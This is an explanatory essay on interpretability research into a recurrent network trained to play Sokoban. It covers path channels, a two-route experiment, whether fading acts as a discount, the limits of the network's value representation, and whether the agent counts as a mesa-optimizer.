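- A classical search computes a score for a plan and stores it. In the DRC, the squares of a route influence one another in both directions, and the route's strength is whatever they settle into.
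- The activations do not record the length of the plan, although the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step.

The last difference matters most. Every plan that solves a level earns the same +10, and the points for moving boxes on and off targets add up to the same total, so without a discount the returns of two successful plans differ only because of their lengths. A value function that ignores length could therefore separate solutions from failures but not rank the solutions.

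The later wording is more cautious. The first title included "a transition model and value function", while the published title names path channels and plan extension kernels. According to the published abstract, a high activation means that a box on that square will get pushed in the channel's direction. In the conference slides, the researchers say they can identify "sort of a value function". The experiments support the published description better, because they mostly test whether the channels predict and control moves.

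The DRC does have a value function in the ordinary sense, since its final layer estimates the return. This estimate is a single number for the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish it from the path activations, although they suspect that the network computes it from those activations.

### A longer route that wins

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to its target, 13 and 7 squares long, to test which one the network favours. They wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, except for the last few squares before the target, and let the network complete them.

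| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route the network chose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

In the first case both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation and suppressed the other.

A Bellman backup with a penalty of 0.1 per step would give the shorter route a higher value both times. If this were the last box and each square took one step, the return would be 11 − 0.7 = 10.3 for the shorter route and 11 − 1.3 = 9.7 for the longer one. With the training discount of 0.97, the returns would be 8.52 and 6.54.

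Each time a route turns, the agent needs at least two extra steps to walk around the box, so the longer route could take fewer steps if the shorter one had more than three additional turns. Even then, value iteration would choose the same route in both versions, because the level is the same and the final values do not depend on the starting table, whereas one missing square changed the DRC's choice.

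This makes the experiment a disturbance test like those on the maze solvers. The DRC is not path independent on this level, in Anil and colleagues' terms, because two starting states led to two different plans. Winner-take-all can easily produce this dependence on the starting state. In the previous section's numerical example, down beat right when both started at 0.5. If right starts at 0.6 instead, with the same weights, down falls to zero in the fourth round and right wins.

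Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network favours a plan that is close to completion over a plan that is short. In normal play the shortest plan is usually also the first to near completion, because all routes start from scratch. If each round adds a square at both ends, a 7-square route connects after about four rounds and a 13-square route after about seven. Breadth-first search also finds shortest routes by reaching them first, without storing a cost for each step. If someone filled in most of a long route beforehand, it would make the same mistake as the DRC and choose that route over a shorter one.

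When both routes lacked two squares, the longer one won, which finishing first does not explain. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this result to the linear extension kernels, which delivered a stronger activation along the longer route. The shape of the routes may therefore matter, since turn kernels are weaker, and so may their direction, since some directions support themselves more strongly than others. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this test on only one level. The longer route was on the left, so testing a mirrored copy would show whether the network simply favours that side. These doubts about why the longer route won do not affect the finding that the starting state can change the choice.

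### Whether fading works as a discount

Planned routes fade on large boards, as the previous section described. A discount also shrinks a signal by a factor at each step, so the fading could in principle be a form of discounting.

The size of the effect doesn't match the discount used in training. With a discount of 0.97, a reward on the fifteenth move is still weighted at 65%, but the DRC's routes on the 40×40 board could not grow beyond 10–15 squares. Fading also affects routes that grow forward from a box, where there is no reward to discount.

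Plan extension and the Bellman backup also respond differently to larger weights. Multiplying a discount of 0.97 by 1.2 gives 1.164, which would break value iteration because postponing a reward would increase its value. Multiplying the DRC's recurrent kernels by 1.2 helped it solve larger levels.

Fading might still favor shorter routes. If a signal kept 90% of its strength at each square, it would have 48% left after 7 squares and 25% after 13. The experiment with two routes cannot rule this out, because Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in most of both routes by hand, so neither signal had to travel the whole way. The experiment is therefore too weak to support their claim that the activations do not capture plan length at all. A better test would let both routes grow naturally but delay the shorter one so that both connect in the same tick. If the shorter route still arrived with a stronger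 activation, fading would be acting partly as a discount.

### 38 million positions and 256 numbers

With four identical boxes instead of one, an open 8×8 board has 38,122,560 positions, because there are 635,376 ways to place the boxes and 60 squares left for the agent. A true value function assigns a value to each position. Storing one number per square and direction gives only 64 × 4 = 256 numbers, and all 59 path channels together hold only 3,776 on a board of this size.

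This is not necessarily a defect, because the DRC recomputes its numbers for the current board, and a plan for one position does not require values for the other 38 million. But the value of a push often depends on where the other boxes will be when it is made, and a single number on a square cannot represent that.

In this level, X and Y are boxes, P is the player, and each T is a target:

```
# # # # # # # #
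# T . X . . T #
# . . . Y # . #
# . . . P . . #
# # # # # # # #
```

Box X has to move two squares left, and box Y has to move one square up and then two squares right. Both routes are open and neither blocks the other, but the order matters. If the player pushes Y up first, the two boxes end up side by side against the top wall. The player would then have to stand where Y is to push X left, and where X is to push Y right, so neither box can ever move again.

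The player should instead walk around to the right and move X first, which solves the level in 17 moves and returns 12 − 1.7 = 10.3. Pushing Y up first returns −12 by the 120-step limit. Once X is on its target and the player is back below Y, the same push is worth 10.5. A value function over whole positions contains both values, whereas a box-up channel has only one activation on Y's square.

Winner-take-all cannot detect the problem either, because it works between directions on the same square and these two routes share no squares, so the network needs something else to delay Y. The long-term channels could hold Y's push until later, and Taufeeque and colleagues mention rules in the short-term channels that keep boxes from getting stuck. The DRC evidently handles many such conflicts, since it solves most medium levels, but it sometimes pushes a box too early. One would expect this kind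 of mistake from a network that plans the boxes' routes separately and has to work out their order by other means.

### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that is itself an optimizer, which requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. The training procedure is the base optimizer, and the base objective is what it rewards. The trained model's own search compares options using the mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective because training selects only for good results on the training problems.

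"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that mesa-optimizers would be more likely where problems vary a lot, because training cannot tune a separate response to each problem, while a general search procedure works on all of them. It also suggests that memory would make it easier for a network to run a search. The DRC trained on Sokoban meets both conditions, since its training set has 900,000 levels and it carries its hidden state from move to move.

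Taufeeque and colleagues say that they have found a mesa-optimizer, citing the agent's planning process and learned value function. The agent's objective differs from the training reward in that it ignores the step penalty, a difference they consider harmless. In their 2026 slides, they again call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

There is a good case that the DRC agent searches, since it can hold two routes for the same box, drop one and retreat from dead ends. If this is search, it runs through the same kernels that store and extend the plan. The network has no separate part for it, but the blog post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* questions the expectation that a network would contain a distinct optimization module.

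Plan extension in the DRC is a limited kind of search. The slides define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. In the DRC, directions compete on individual squares, and nobody has identified a step that scores complete plans for all four boxes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* sets a similar condition, that an agent must evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, and describes its own evidence for this as suggestive.

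The explicit objective is harder to find. Several channels mark the targets, but a target's location is not itself a score for plans. The obvious candidate for a score is the strength of a route, but the 13-square route won on strength although it was almost certainly worse. An optimizer may have an objective and still search badly, but in that case the objective must be somewhere other than in those strengths. The only other known candidate is the network's estimate of the return, which the network seems to compute from the plan after making it.

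Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the objective a perfect observer would infer from the agent's actions. An observer of ordinary games would infer that the DRC's objective is to find short solutions. But the network may only extend several routes at once and follow whichever is completed first, usually a short one. This resembles their example of the red doors, except that in the DRC the two objectives lead to different behaviour only when researchers write an unusual plan into the network.

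Part of the disagreement is about what "mesa-optimizer" means. In the slides, a mesa-optimizer is an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer, and it doesn't need an explicit objective. The DRC meets that definition fairly easily. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* separates "mesa-search", which involves an internal optimization algorithm, from "mesa-control", a broader category that also includes simpler ways of steering towards a goal. The DRC clearly qualifies as mesa-control. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one.

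A loose definition of "learned optimizer" includes very simple procedures. The short post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, about the work that led to the Sokoban studies, calls a maze solver "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. The post adds that the network's range of goals is too limited for it to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Dead-end filling would not count as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it never compares two paths.

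Researchers could test the DRC's goal more directly by editing the channels that mark targets instead of the channels that hold the plan. If they erased a real target there and added a false one on an empty square, the agent might plan a route to the false target and push a box onto it. That would show that the planning process takes its destination from those channels. It would not show that the agent compares plans by how well they score, because a maze network that fills dead ends should also redraw its path when the goal moves. Testing that would require changing what makes one successful plan better than another, for example by adding a penalty for crossing some squares, and seeing whether the network changes its route without further training.
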